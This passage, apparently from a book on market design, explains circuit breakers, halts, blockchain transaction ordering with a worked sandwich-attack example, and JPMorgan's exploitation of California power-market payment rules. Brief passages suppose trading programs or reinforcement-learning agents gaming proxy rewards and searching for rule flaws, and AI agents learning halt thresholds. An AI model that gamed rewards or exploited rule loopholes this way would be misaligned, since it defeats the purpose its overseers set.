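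*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, an early draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), works out how much a circuit breaker lowers the price at a halt. Without the breaker, the price is an average of the optimists' and pessimists' valuations, weighted by each group's wealth. At the moment of a halt, it equals the pessimists' valuation alone.

Suppose a market closed at $100 yesterday, and bad news then leaves the optimists valuing it at $97 and the pessimists at $93. If the optimists own three-quarters of the wealth, the price without a breaker falls 4%, to $96. With a breaker set at 7%, the optimists pull back, and the price drops to $93 and triggers the halt, so the breaker adds $3 to the fall. If each group owned half of the wealth, the price without a breaker would be $95, and the breaker would add only $2. This is why the draft finds, surprisingly, that a breaker adds more volatility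 when the pessimists own less.

Near the threshold in the model, volatility rises drastically, sharp falls become more likely than sharp rises, and trading surges. A tight limit still prevents some of the widest daily price swings, but it makes moderate ones more common. An exchange that sets the limit by studying price movements from before the rule existed will underestimate how often the rule will stop trading.

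A halt can help or hurt investors, depending on why they trade. A retired couple may sell shares because they can no longer afford a large loss, and a halt that blocks the sale leaves them with a risk that someone else would have accepted. A speculator with mistaken beliefs may be better off if a halt prevents the trade. In the model, a circuit breaker lowers overall welfare when the need to reduce risk is important enough as a motive for trading, and raises it when irrational speculation dominates. An exchange can run a halt without knowing anyone's motives, but it can't tell from prices alone whether the halt helps.

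Chen and colleagues tested the model on E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating pace and trading increased, as the model predicts. But large falls tend to be turbulent even in markets without a circuit breaker, so it is hard to say how much of this the threshold caused.

Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found the opposite in Europe. Across 3,271 short interruptions on two major trading venues, trading slowed and volatility fell as prices approached the limit, and falling prices even reversed. The result was the same where the exchange published the limit as where it kept the limit secret and traders could not have rushed towards it.

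The two findings are easier to reconcile if the magnet effect depends on how long and how completely a halt prevents investors from selling than if any halt produces it. The interruptions Clapham studied were brief and applied to single securities, so investors could still sell something else, whereas a market-wide halt leaves them little they can sell. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) reports mixed results across the wider literature, partly because halts differ so much in design. Market-wide halts are also so rare that most studies have had to use individual shares or futures.

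### China's four days

China's experience supports the idea that longer halts pull prices toward the limit more strongly. After a turbulent 2015, its regulator introduced a circuit breaker based on the CSI 300 index of large companies. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January 2016, the first day of trading under the rule, the index hit the 5% limit and then, seven minutes after trading resumed, the 7% limit. On 7 January it hit both again, and the session lasted only 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

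Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order-driven markets*, examined more than 30 million observations from these two days. Prices tended to fall further as the market approached a limit, and the effect was larger for the limit that ended trading for the day than for the one that triggered a 15-minute halt. Riskier shares and those that were harder to sell were affected most.

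The two limits were also only two percentage points apart, so once trading resumed at 5% down, a further fall of that size would stop everyone from trading until the next day. The US had a milder version of this problem on 27 October 1997, when its breaker tripped for the first time. Trading stopped for 30 minutes after the Dow Jones index fell by 350 points, or about 4.5%. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the index was down 550 points, which was the next limit, and the market closed early. The market steadied the next day, and regulators later widened the limits.

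### What happened in the US in 2015 and 2020

On 24 August 2015, US share prices fell sharply at the opening after heavy falls in China. The S&P 500 fell by less than 7%, so the market-wide circuit breaker did not trip. But the price bands for single shares triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. That was about 30 times the daily average in 2025.

The pauses disrupted the pricing of exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Market makers normally keep a fund's price in line with the prices of the shares in it. With many of those shares paused or not yet trading, market makers could not work out what the funds were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. Each pause may have made sense for the share concerned, but together the pauses removed information that traders needed to price other securities.

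The market-wide breaker next tripped in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and stopped trading four times in ten days. The market did not reach the 13% limit on any of those days, but the halts may not be the reason. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, told Vereckey that the data showed no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market as the index neared the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. If so, investors were absorbing very bad news in an orderly way, and the breaker only delayed them.

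### Korea in 2026

South Korea has used halts far more often. Its full circuit breaker stops trading for 20 minutes after a fall of 8%, while a milder rule, called a sidecar, suspends only program trading for five minutes. On the main market, KOSPI, a sidecar starts when the price of index futures has moved by at least 5% for one minute (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). The sidecar stops programs from sending orders in the direction of the move, but individual investors and everyone in the futures market can still trade. The aim is to keep programs from carrying a sudden move in futures over to shares.

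By 30 July 2026 the exchange had imposed 43 sidecars on KOSPI and 29 on Kosdaq, a second market with its own thresholds. Some of these 72 suspensions were for rising prices. On 28 and 29 July the exchange suspended selling by programs, but the losses continued. On the 29th it had to stop all trading, for the eighth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

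Critics told Lee that orders may pile up during the five-minute suspension and flood in afterwards, and that investors may rush to trade before a suspension starts. The second complaint describes the magnet effect, which nobody has yet tested for in the 2026 data. Most sidecars were not followed by a full halt, but this doesn't show that the sidecars prevented one, because most 5% moves would probably have stopped short of 8% anyway.

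Defenders of the system reply that the falls were a correction. Shin Se-don, an emeritus professor of economics, told Lee that the market had overheated and that nobody had complained while it was rising. News reports give this view some support, since they linked the July falls to doubts about spending on artificial intelligence and to fighting between the US and Iran. Either could be a reason to value shares less, and stopping programs for five minutes would not remove it.

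But a correction doesn't explain every fall. On 15 October, Kosdaq dropped by more than 7% despite a sidecar and a full halt. *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that by the following afternoon the index had regained more than 5% and the exchange was suspending program buying. Given that rebound, at least some of the first day's selling seems to have gone too far, and the halts did not prevent it.

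In September, during a calm that did not last, Im (2026) put the year's total at 81 in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*. On 6 November the exchange stopped trading three minutes after the market opened, the tenth full halt of the year by the count in *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (The Korea Times, 2026). On 23 November it imposed a sidecar for the second session in a row, with KOSPI at about 4,211 (*Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, The Korea Times, 2026). The index had been at about 7,404 during the sixth full halt, on 7 July (*South Korea's KOSPI tumbles 8%, triggering circuit breakers*, CNA, 2026). It therefore fell 43% in four and a half months, during which there were at least four more full halts.

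### What prices alone don't reveal

The five-second pause in Chicago and Korea's sidecars both work without anyone reading a trading program. The Chicago pause was triggered when the order book was too thin to absorb a run of sales, while Korea's sidecars depend on how far futures have moved since the previous day. Im points out that such a move could reflect a real danger to the market, a temporary gap between futures and share prices, or one large program trade.

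A trading halt can help even when the exchange doesn't know why prices are falling. It can prevent trades at absurd prices, give a firm time to switch off a faulty program, and let the exchange gather orders for an auction when buyers are slow to arrive. But a halt won't attract buyers at the earlier price if news has made the shares worth less. A market-wide halt also misses faults that affect only some shares, like Knight Capital's in 2012.

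Chen told Vereckey that regulators should look for more direct evidence of disorderly trading than price alone. An exchange could do this without inspecting anyone's code, because it could see in its own order book that buy orders had almost vanished, as they had in Chicago in 2010. Chen also recommended wider limits for markets that are normally more volatile, because a tight limit there will keep stopping ordinary trading and trigger the magnet effect more often.

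Lee reports that the US dropped its own sidecar in 1999 after the SEC found that trading halts could make it harder for the market to find the right price. Hong Kong lets trading in a share continue for five minutes after a sharp move, but only within a fixed price range. Investors can still sell during those minutes, so they have less reason to rush.

### Crypto without a common halt

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many exchanges, and no rule can halt trading on all of them at once. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened a new 100% tariff on Chinese goods, crypto exchanges forcibly closed more than $19bn of positions that traders had taken with borrowed money, according to the data company CoinGlass.

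Suppose a trader puts up $10 and borrows $90 to buy $100 of bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the trader's $10, so the exchange's software sells the bitcoin before that happens. The sale pushes the price down and may force the software to sell another trader's holdings. Like the mutual fund's program in 2010, the software keeps selling even when buyers are scarce.

Prices also diverged between exchanges. A token called USDe, which is meant to be worth $1, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed close to $1 elsewhere. A price band based on prices from several exchanges could have blocked the worst trades on Binance. Binance could have halted trading, but its customers would then have been unable to trade there while prices moved on other exchanges.

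A market-wide halt would have interrupted the chain of forced sales. But it would also have left lenders exposed to further falls, and traders who feared being trapped might have sold sooner. Bitcoin recovered part of its loss by the next day without a halt. The episode is therefore good evidence for limits on borrowing and for price bands, but weaker evidence for halting the whole market.

### Halts at night

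US stock exchanges plan to extend trading through most of the night from 6 December 2026, subject to SEC approval. Cooley's *24-Hour Trading* notes that the "24-hour" day will last 23 hours. The existing price bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., and the 7% and 13% halts only until 3:25 p.m.

In May the exchanges proposed temporary price bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026) bases them on two prices, the official close and the last ordinary trade before 7:45 p.m. The upper limit would be 20% above the higher price, and the lower limit 20% below the lower one. A share that closed at $50 and last traded at $48 could move between $38.40 and $60. For shares worth at least $1, each limit must also be at least $3 from the price it is based on, so a $10 share could fall by 30%.

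These bands would stay fixed overnight. Suppose a company admits at 10 p.m. to a fraud that makes the $50 share worth $30. Nobody could sell it below $38.40, so trading would either stop or continue only with buyers who had missed the news. *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (Clancy, 2026) reports that participants at an SEC roundtable on 17 September raised this kind of problem.

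The exchanges accept that the bands may hold back price changes, but expect this to affect only a minority of shares. They think the protection against mistaken trades outweighs this drawback, because few people trade at night. If a band is clearly holding back a share's price, the exchange that lists the share could halt it until the overnight session ends. Somebody would then have to judge whether the orders outside the band reflected news or a mistake. The exchanges plan to collect data on night trading and later replace the fixed bands with ones that move.

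### Halts for AI traders

In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at a European Central Bank conference in June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden asked whether regulators need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market when faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She raised the question because trading firms' limited use of autonomous AI could change quickly, and many AI agents responding to the same trigger in the same way could make a stressed market more volatile.

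She posed this as a research question and did not propose a rule. The Bank is working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to simulate which features of AI agents lead to herding. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, still saw a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

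A switch that stopped only AI agents would resemble Korea's sidecar. Exchanges would have to know which orders came from such agents, and everyone else could keep selling. Stopping the agents altogether would also remove any that were buying. A halt for the whole market avoids these problems, but AI agents could learn where its threshold lies, just as people can. If many of them ran on the same few models, they might all sell at the same distance from it. The Bank's simulations could test for this by running the same agents with and without a halt, which is impossible in a real crash.

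## Has market design tamed transaction reordering on blockchains?

Blockchains are a stricter test of external governance than stock exchanges. Anyone can run a trading bot anonymously, no regulator can routinely ask how the bot works, and the rules are mostly software. Developers have repeatedly redesigned how blockchains order transactions, partly to stop bots from profiting at other users' expense. The new rules have reduced some waste, but much of the profit remains, and on Ethereum a handful of firms now decide the order of most transactions.

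### A sandwich trade

Much blockchain trading takes place on decentralized exchanges, which are programs that hold reserves of two assets and trade with anyone. A common type sets its price by keeping the product of the two reserves constant:

x · y = k

Suppose x is 1,320 tokens and y is $132,000, so a token costs about $100 and k is 174,240,000. A user sends $13,200 to buy tokens. The exchange would then hold $145,200 and keep 174,240,000 ÷ 145,200 = 1,200 tokens, so the user would receive 120. (Real exchanges also charge a small fee, which this example ignores.)

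A bot that sees the order waiting can place one trade just before it and another just after.

1. The bot spends $13,200 and receives 120 tokens, which leaves the exchange with 1,200 tokens and $145,200.
2. The user's order goes through at the worse price. The exchange now holds $158,400 and 1,100 tokens, so the user receives only 100.
3. The bot sells its 120 tokens back for about $15,580.

The bot has made about $2,380. The user has lost 20 tokens, worth $2,000 at the starting price, and the remaining $380 comes from the investors who supplied the exchange's reserves. Traders call this a sandwich. The bot takes very little risk if the three trades happen in that order, so control over the order is valuable.

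Users can protect themselves by setting a minimum number of tokens they will accept. If the user in the example insists on at least 115 tokens, the bot can spend only about $2,970 in the first step, and its profit falls to about $600. Like a price collar, the minimum works without anyone knowing how the bot operates. But if the user sets it too high, the order will also fail when ordinary trading moves the price.

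Other kinds of MEV don't depend on a victim's order. If a token costs $100 on a decentralized exchange and $103 on a conventional crypto exchange, a bot can buy it on the first and sell it on the second. That brings the two prices together, but the investors who supply the decentralized exchange's tokens lose money by selling at a stale price, much like the market makers whom fast traders snipe. The bot only has to arrive first, so hiding users' orders doesn't stop it.

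### From open bidding to private auctions

Messias and Torres (2026), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, credit Philip Daian and colleagues with the first formal account of MEV, in 2019. The computers that then ordered Ethereum's transactions, called miners, usually put those with the highest fees first. Bots that spotted the same opportunity publicly outbid one another, raising their offers repeatedly within seconds. A failed transaction still takes up space and costs its sender a fee, so the losing bids crowded out ordinary users and made their transactions more expensive.

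Flashbots, a research and development company, moved much of this bidding into a private auction in 2021. Bots sent miners bundles of transactions in a fixed order and a payment, and losing bundles never reached the blockchain. The auction reduced the waste from public bidding but did not stop sandwich attacks, and even made them safer for the bots because a bundle went through in full or not at all.

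The bots had to trust miners not to copy their trades. That trust became harder to sustain in September 2022, when Ethereum replaced miners with a much larger and more varied group of validators. Flashbots responded with MEV-Boost, software that separates building a block from proposing it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*.

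1. Users send transactions to the public pool or privately to a builder.
2. Searchers, who run the bots, look for profitable opportunities and send bundles to builders.
3. Builders combine bundles and other transactions into complete blocks, and each offers the proposer a payment for choosing its block.
4. Relays, which both sides trust, check the blocks and show the proposer only the highest bid and a header, which identifies the block without revealing its contents.
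5. The proposer signs the header, and the relay then releases the full block.

Because proposers commit before they see the transactions, they can't steal the searchers' trades. A small validator can also earn as much from a block as a large one without knowing anything about trading. Validators adopted the system quickly, and by December 2025 it produced more than 92.5% of blocks. According to a study cited in *SoK* (2026), a survey of MEV research, proposers kept about 90% of the profits in the early months and builders kept the rest.

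### Why a few builders win

The separation spread MEV income among validators but concentrated block building. In late 2022, no builder had more than 20% of the market. By September 2024, two builders, Titan and Beaverbuild, together had 87.7%.

Suppose every builder can assemble a block worth 0.10 ETH (Ethereum's currency) from public orders, and one of them also receives private orders worth 0.03 ETH. Its rivals can't bid more than 0.10 ETH without losing money, so it can win with a bid of 0.101 ETH and keep 0.029 ETH. Searchers earn nothing from a bundle unless it gets into a block, so they prefer builders that win often. Builders that rarely win therefore have trouble attracting the exclusive orders they need to win.

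Zhang and colleagues measured how unevenly 164,249 streams of orders reached different builders between September 2023 and August 2025. The 75 streams they classified as exclusive brought in 71% of builders' trading-related revenue. From October 2024, however, the leaders' market shares no longer closely followed their daily income from exclusive orders, and small builders that gained such orders mostly failed to grow. Zhang and colleagues conclude that separating builders from proposers inevitably leads to concentration, because the largest builders have lower costs, better information and established relationships with searchers. The evidence comes from one market with no comparison, so it supports their explanation better than their claim that concentration is inevitable.

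Flashbots, Beaverbuild and the software company Nethermind responded with BuilderNet, whose operators share orders inside secure hardware. It produced 25.5% of blocks in January 2026, but it mostly took over Beaverbuild's orders, so block building became only slightly less concentrated. More recently, Rated's live dashboard, *PBS Landscape*, showed Titan with 50.6% of roughly one day's blocks, BuilderNet with 29.9% and Quasar, a newer builder, with 15.5%.

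Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) calculates a score of 3,186 for builders, 2.5 times the score for miners before the 2022 change. The shares in Rated's snapshot give about 3,700. A builder with half the market can delay a transaction by leaving it out of its blocks, and if the other large builders do the same, the user may wait a long time.

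The auctions didn't end the race for speed either. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race* finds that the number of competitive bids at one leading relay tripled after January 2023, growing by 73% a year. Builders revise their bids until the last moment, so they have the same reason as stock traders to pay for faster connections.

### The $25m case

In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, made about $25m in 12 seconds at the expense of trading bots. Prosecutors alleged that the brothers, who ran an Ethereum validator, lured the bots into a trap by exploiting a flaw in MEV-Boost. They were indicted in May 2024 on charges that included wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. Their three-week trial ended without a verdict in November 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025).

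On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she found that they had made no material misrepresentation, which the fraud charges required, and had not traded on a regulated market whose rules banned their conduct. In *Code is Law*, Toon (2026) quotes her view that the scheme may have "frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design. She did not decide whether the scheme was moral or broke some other law.

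Prosecutors identified the brothers, so operating on a blockchain doesn't guarantee anonymity, but the brothers were not penalized. When a trader does something a stock exchange's software failed to prevent, the exchange can rely on its rulebook and on laws against manipulation. Ethereum has no terms of use, so the prosecution had to use a general law against fraud. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, had worried that a conviction would let the government write its own code of conduct for validators. The acquittal avoids that, but it leaves Ethereum more dependent on software to prevent such conduct.

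### An express lane on Arbitrum

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there, tried selling priority directly. Its sequencer, the single computer that orders transactions, used to handle them in order of arrival, which rewarded speed and gave bots a reason to send many copies of the same trade. In April 2025 Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which sells the use of an express lane one minute at a time through a sealed-bid, second-price auction. Everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds.

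Messias and Torres examined data from January 2025 to April 2026, including 494,608 auctions and 48.5 million express transactions. Three firms won 99.74% of the auctions. Two were the trading firms Selini Capital and Wintermute. The third was Kairos, a service that buys the express lane and resells access one transaction at a time. The median auction attracted only two bids.

The auctions raised 2,442.84 ETH, or about $7.1m, for the organization that governs Arbitrum, an average of about $14 a minute. In February 2026 Selini and Wintermute began to use Kairos and bid against each other less often. Kairos then won 91% of auctions, and the average price fell from between $10 and $30 a minute to $5.65.

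Collusion lowers the price in a second-price auction by keeping a strong bidder out, and a reseller can have the same effect without any agreement to keep bids low. For example, two firms that value a minute of access at $30 and $25 would push the price to $25 by bidding against each other. If both rent from a reseller instead, and the reseller's only rival bids $5, the price is $5.

Timeboost was also meant to reduce spam, yet 30.49% of express transactions failed. In one block, Kairos forwarded six transactions and four failed, but all six succeeded when Messias and Torres replayed each one separately. The trades had apparently interfered with one another, and Kairos earned nothing from the failed ones. A corrective tax on messages would have charged for each attempt, but Timeboost charged mainly for each minute of express access, so extra attempts cost little once someone had paid for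 that minute.

Messias and Torres conclude that Timeboost moved spam into the express lane instead of eliminating it. However, the share of all Arbitrum transactions that failed fell slightly after Timeboost launched, from 13.83% to 12.61%. Without comparing Arbitrum to a similar network, we can't tell whether Timeboost caused this drop or prevented a larger one. A failed transaction is also only a rough sign of spam, since an honest trade can fail when the price moves.

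In September 2026 Arbitrum voted to replace Timeboost with an auction in which users bid for each transaction's place in the order. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) reports that each round will initially last 125 milliseconds. The new auction resembles Ethereum's old bidding wars, but Arbitrum users send transactions privately to the sequencer, so bots can't watch rivals' bids and raise their own in response.

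### Faster auctions on Base

Base, another network built on Ethereum, already uses auctions of this kind. In July 2025 it replaced each two-second auction with ten 200-millisecond auctions. Anchuri and colleagues, who work for Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, compared 3,032 searchers with 8,053 similarly active accounts. The change cut searchers' priority fees by 59% of their earlier average. In a shorter auction, fewer rivals have time to notice the same opportunity, so the winner can bid less.

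The change's effect on spam is less clear, because Anchuri and colleagues recorded how often transactions failed but could not separate the effect of shorter auctions from other market changes. They found that speed still decided some outcomes. In up to 2.7% of contested opportunities, measured by value, a higher bid failed because a lower one had arrived in an earlier auction. Even shorter auctions would probably save searchers little more in fees, because bids are already approaching a minimum.

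Wise (2026), in *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades*, describes an investigation into Solana, a fast blockchain separate from Ethereum. It alleges that some validators sell early access to the trades they receive for their blocks, starting at about $1,000 a month. If the allegation is right, keeping trades out of public view doesn't protect users from the validators who put them in order.

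### A builder's free option

Ethereum's next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, will write the separation of builders from proposers into the network's own rules, so they no longer have to rely on relays. It reached the Sepolia test network on 6 October 2026. Later that month, developers had not chosen a date for the main network (Chowdhary, 2026, *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation*). They have since postponed the launch on the Hoodi test network from 26 October to 15 December (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*). A main-network launch before 2027 is therefore very unlikely.

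Under the new rules, builders put down a deposit. The proposer commits to a builder's block at the start of a 12-second slot, and the network takes the winning bid from the builder's balance. The builder must then reveal the block on time, and a committee of validators checks that it did. If the builder misses the deadline, the slot stays empty, but the proposer still gets paid. *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026) notes that the auction stays the same, with the winner paying its own bid, so the upgrade doesn't remove the advantage of exclusive orders.

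The new arrangement also creates a loophole. *The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (Mazorra, Öz and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a casino that lets players cancel a roulette spin after seeing the result. In the design it studies, a builder must reveal the main part of the block within four seconds, but has until the tenth second to deliver extra data that other networks store on Ethereum. The data takes about two seconds to spread, so the builder can wait about eight seconds before deciding whether to release it.

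If the builder has bought a token on Ethereum to sell on another exchange, it can watch the price during those seconds. Let Π be what the block turns out to be worth to the builder before it pays its bid. A builder that has to deliver receives Π even when that is a loss, while one that can withhold the block receives

max(0, Π)

and owes the bid either way. In one of Titan's past blocks, Π started at about 0.058 ETH but fell to a loss of 0.064 ETH within eight seconds, because the price of ETH dropped. Withholding that block would have saved Titan 0.064 ETH. Everyone else with a transaction in the block would have had to wait.

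Mazorra and colleagues applied this test to about 1.9 million blocks from January 2024 to March 2025. Withholding would have been profitable in only 0.82% of them, but in up to 6% on the most volatile days, when users most need their trades to go through. These figures probably understate the problem, because builders that knew they could cancel would make larger and riskier trades. Most of the team works for Flashbots, whose MEV-Boost system the upgrade is meant to replace, but the loophole follows from the published design.

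Shortening the window from eight seconds to four would more than halve the number of blocks worth withholding, but the extra data would have less time to spread, which would reduce how much the network could carry. A penalty of 0.075 ETH for each withheld block would cut that number by about 75%.

Mazorra and colleagues also tested a penalty that adjusts itself:

new penalty = max(0, old penalty + η · (w − α))

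Here w is 1 if the builder withheld the last block and 0 if it delivered, α is the tolerated share of withheld blocks, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α set at 0.1% and η at about 0.0118 ETH, the penalty rises by about 0.0118 ETH after a withheld block and falls by about 0.00001 ETH after a delivered one, so 999 deliveries offset one failure. On the historical data, this kept withholding to 0.096% of blocks with an average penalty of 0.104 ETH. A fixed penalty had to be nearly five times as high to achieve a similar result. To set the penalty, the network would need data only on whether each block arrived, not on the builder's strategy or even the price of ETH.

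However, penalties require builders to hold more capital, which favours large builders. They would also fall most heavily on small builders that depend on trading against outside exchanges. Withholding would have been profitable in 23% of one tiny builder's blocks, compared with 0.66% of Titan's. And because the penalty reduces what builders will bid, a proposer and a builder could both gain by making a private deal outside the system.

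### Batches and encryption

Other designs try to make reordering trades unprofitable. The exchange CoW Swap collects trades into batches, and trades in the same batch can share one price, as in the batch auctions proposed for stock markets. The bot in the sandwich example would then pay the same price as the user, so it would gain nothing by buying first. But CoW Swap's trades still have to enter an Ethereum block, and Zhang and colleagues note that orders from such exchanges often go exclusively to preferred builders. The design can therefore protect its users while adding to the advantage of the largest builders.

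Encryption hides a transaction until the network has fixed its place in the order. In one version, a committee shares the key, and enough members must cooperate to decrypt a transaction. This keeps bots from reading an order in time to sandwich it, but users have to trust the committee not to decrypt orders early. Messias and Torres add that such systems tend to be complicated and slow. Secure hardware is a simpler alternative, though users have to trust the hardware. *Boost+* (2026) reports that the networks Solana, Base and Unichain have adopted versions of this approach.

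Neither method stops a bot from trading on a price change elsewhere. Mazorra and colleagues also find that reducing sandwiches and similar MEV would make Glamsterdam's free option worse, because builders would more often gain by withholding a block. Profits from this MEV give a builder a reason to deliver the block even when its other trades have lost money.

The computer scientists Maryam Bahrani, Pranav Garimidi and Tim Roughgarden proved that when block producers can profit from the contents of a block, no fee mechanism, apart from trivial ones, can be incentive compatible for both users and producers. Suppose a user would pay up to $5 for a transaction, but the producer would gain $4 by leaving it out. If the fee is fixed at $2, the user has no reason to lie about the transaction's value, but the producer makes more by leaving it out. If the fee rises with the user's bid, the producer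 may include the transaction, but the user then has a reason to bid less than $5. The proof doesn't rule out designs that work reasonably well, but it explains why a better fee formula can't solve the whole problem.

### Who gained

The payments that validators receive through MEV-Boost have fallen. Coin Metrics' *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* attributes the drop to improvements in the network, including private transactions that bots can't see, and also mentions competition from other networks. Some users are therefore probably losing less to sandwich attacks. But the drop in payments is weak evidence of how much less, because trading has also moved to other networks, and builders with exclusive orders can pay validators a smaller share of what they earn.

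Private auctions took much of the failed bidding off Ethereum, and MEV-Boost gave small validators income they could not have earned alone. Developers achieved these improvements without inspecting any bot's code. The profit from arbitrage has mostly moved between searchers, builders and validators as the rules changed. Greenfield Capital, an investor in Titan's parent company, estimates that Titan builds about half of Ethereum's blocks but keeps 80% to 85% of what builders have left after paying proposers.

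Titan also benefited from the attempt to make block building more open. Greenfield Capital found that when Beaverbuild moved into BuilderNet, most of the suppliers that had sent orders to Beaverbuild came to prefer Titan. They included jaredfromsubway, one of the best-known sandwich bots.

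## What happens when traders profit from the rules themselves?

Titan gained from BuilderNet without having to look for a weakness in its design. Other traders search for such weaknesses, and exploiting a flaw in a market's rules can earn them more than ordinary trading. Such exploits challenge the assumption that the rules cover harmful acts.

### Paying for what can be measured

A written rule has to refer to something a governor can record, such as a bid, a cancelled order or a closing price. The governor's goal is usually harder to record, so the rule uses a proxy.

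An exchange might pay market makers $1 for every minute they keep an offer in the order book, so that investors can trade at any time. A simple program that always quotes near the market price earns the payment by providing that service. A program that tries more strategies may find that offering a $10 share at $500 earns the same payment without any risk. If the exchange then requires offers to be within five cents of the best price, the program may learn to quote only in minutes when nobody wants to trade. Trying more strategies can't lower the program's maximum earnings, because its old strategy is still available, but it can reduce the service the exchange gets in return.

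A proxy can distort behaviour even when nobody is looking for a loophole. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. In a simple version, the worker will put in a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind which task they go to. Let m be the hours spent on the measured task, w the wage and b a bonus:

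pay = w + b · m

Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one takes no extra effort and raises the worker's pay, so even a tiny bonus leads the worker to spend every hour on the measured task. If the unmeasured task is essential to the employer, the best bonus is zero. One of Holmström and Milgrom's examples is paying teachers according to test scores, which may lead them to neglect teaching creative thinking. Few real tasks are such close substitutes, so a bonus usually shifts only some of the worker's effort.

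In Becker's theory, a larger fine deters better. But if the fine is based on a poor proxy, raising it can also deter more of the useful behaviour. Direct Edge may have found this when it penalized high order-to-trade ratios.

### JPMorgan's power plants

JPMorgan took over leases on old gas-fired power plants in southern California when it bought the bank Bear Stearns in 2008. The rent was about $170m a year, and the plants usually cost more to run than their electricity was worth. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how JPMorgan made such plants profitable.

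CAISO, which operates California's wholesale electricity market, takes bids from power plants a day ahead, and its software selects the plants that will run. Some of them would lose money at the market price, so CAISO makes up the difference. The Troutman Energy Report (2013) explains that this is meant to ensure that a selected plant recovers at least the cost of starting up and running at its minimum output. In simplified form,

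make-whole payment = max(0, bid cost − market revenue)

A plant that bid $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh) when the market price was $30 would receive another $20 per MWh. But "bid cost" meant the price the plant asked for, and CAISO let plants ask for up to twice their estimated cost of running at minimum output.

In September 2010 JPMorgan began to use this rule with two units it had rented at Huntington Beach.

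1. For the first 91 MWh in each hour, it asked for about $90 per MWh, twice the estimated cost. Market prices averaged $30 to $35.
2. For any further output, up to about 225 MWh, it bid −$30, which meant offering to pay CAISO to take the electricity. Averaged over the full output, the bid came to only about $19, so the software often selected the plant.
3. On the day itself, JPMorgan offered to buy back the extra output at slightly more than the expected price. CAISO often accepted and told the plant to run at its minimum.
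4. CAISO then paid the full $90 for the minimum output. Because of a flaw in the actual formula, the negative bids barely reduced this payment, and JPMorgan also kept market revenue for the same electricity.

On 22 September, one unit earned $71,962 in the market and spent $106,567 on gas and other running costs. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned the loss into a profit of $125,382. Over six months, the two units lost $7.6m at market prices and made $27m after these payments, before rent.

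Staff who monitored bids and payments at CAISO and at MISO, the market operator in the Midwest, referred JPMorgan's bidding to FERC several times. When CAISO's monitors asked about the bids in spring 2011, JPMorgan's traders said they wanted CAISO to select the plants and wanted to respond to prices on the day, but they did not mention the make-whole payments.

In March 2011 CAISO asked FERC to let it change the rule. In April JPMorgan began bidding −$30 for the last hours of one day and $999 for the first two hours of the next. Because CAISO's software planned one day at a time and a plant can't cut its output instantly, CAISO had to keep buying after midnight, at $999 when the market price was about $12. In all, JPMorgan's bids prompted the two operators to request five urgent rule changes in 2011 and 2012, and FERC approved them all. JPMorgan started ten of its twelve strategies after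 FERC's enforcement staff had begun investigating.

The traders could do this without reading the operators' software, by trying different bids, studying the daily results and learning to predict the payments. Some attempts failed, including one in the Midwest that lost $139,000 in a day because MISO's system blocked the payment. A reinforcement-learning program could search for flaws in much the same way, but faster.

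In July 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay a $285m penalty and give up $125m in alleged profits and interest, a total of $410m. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. If $125m is a fair measure of the gain, Becker's formula implies that paying $410m would deter a firm that thought its chance of being caught was above about 30%.

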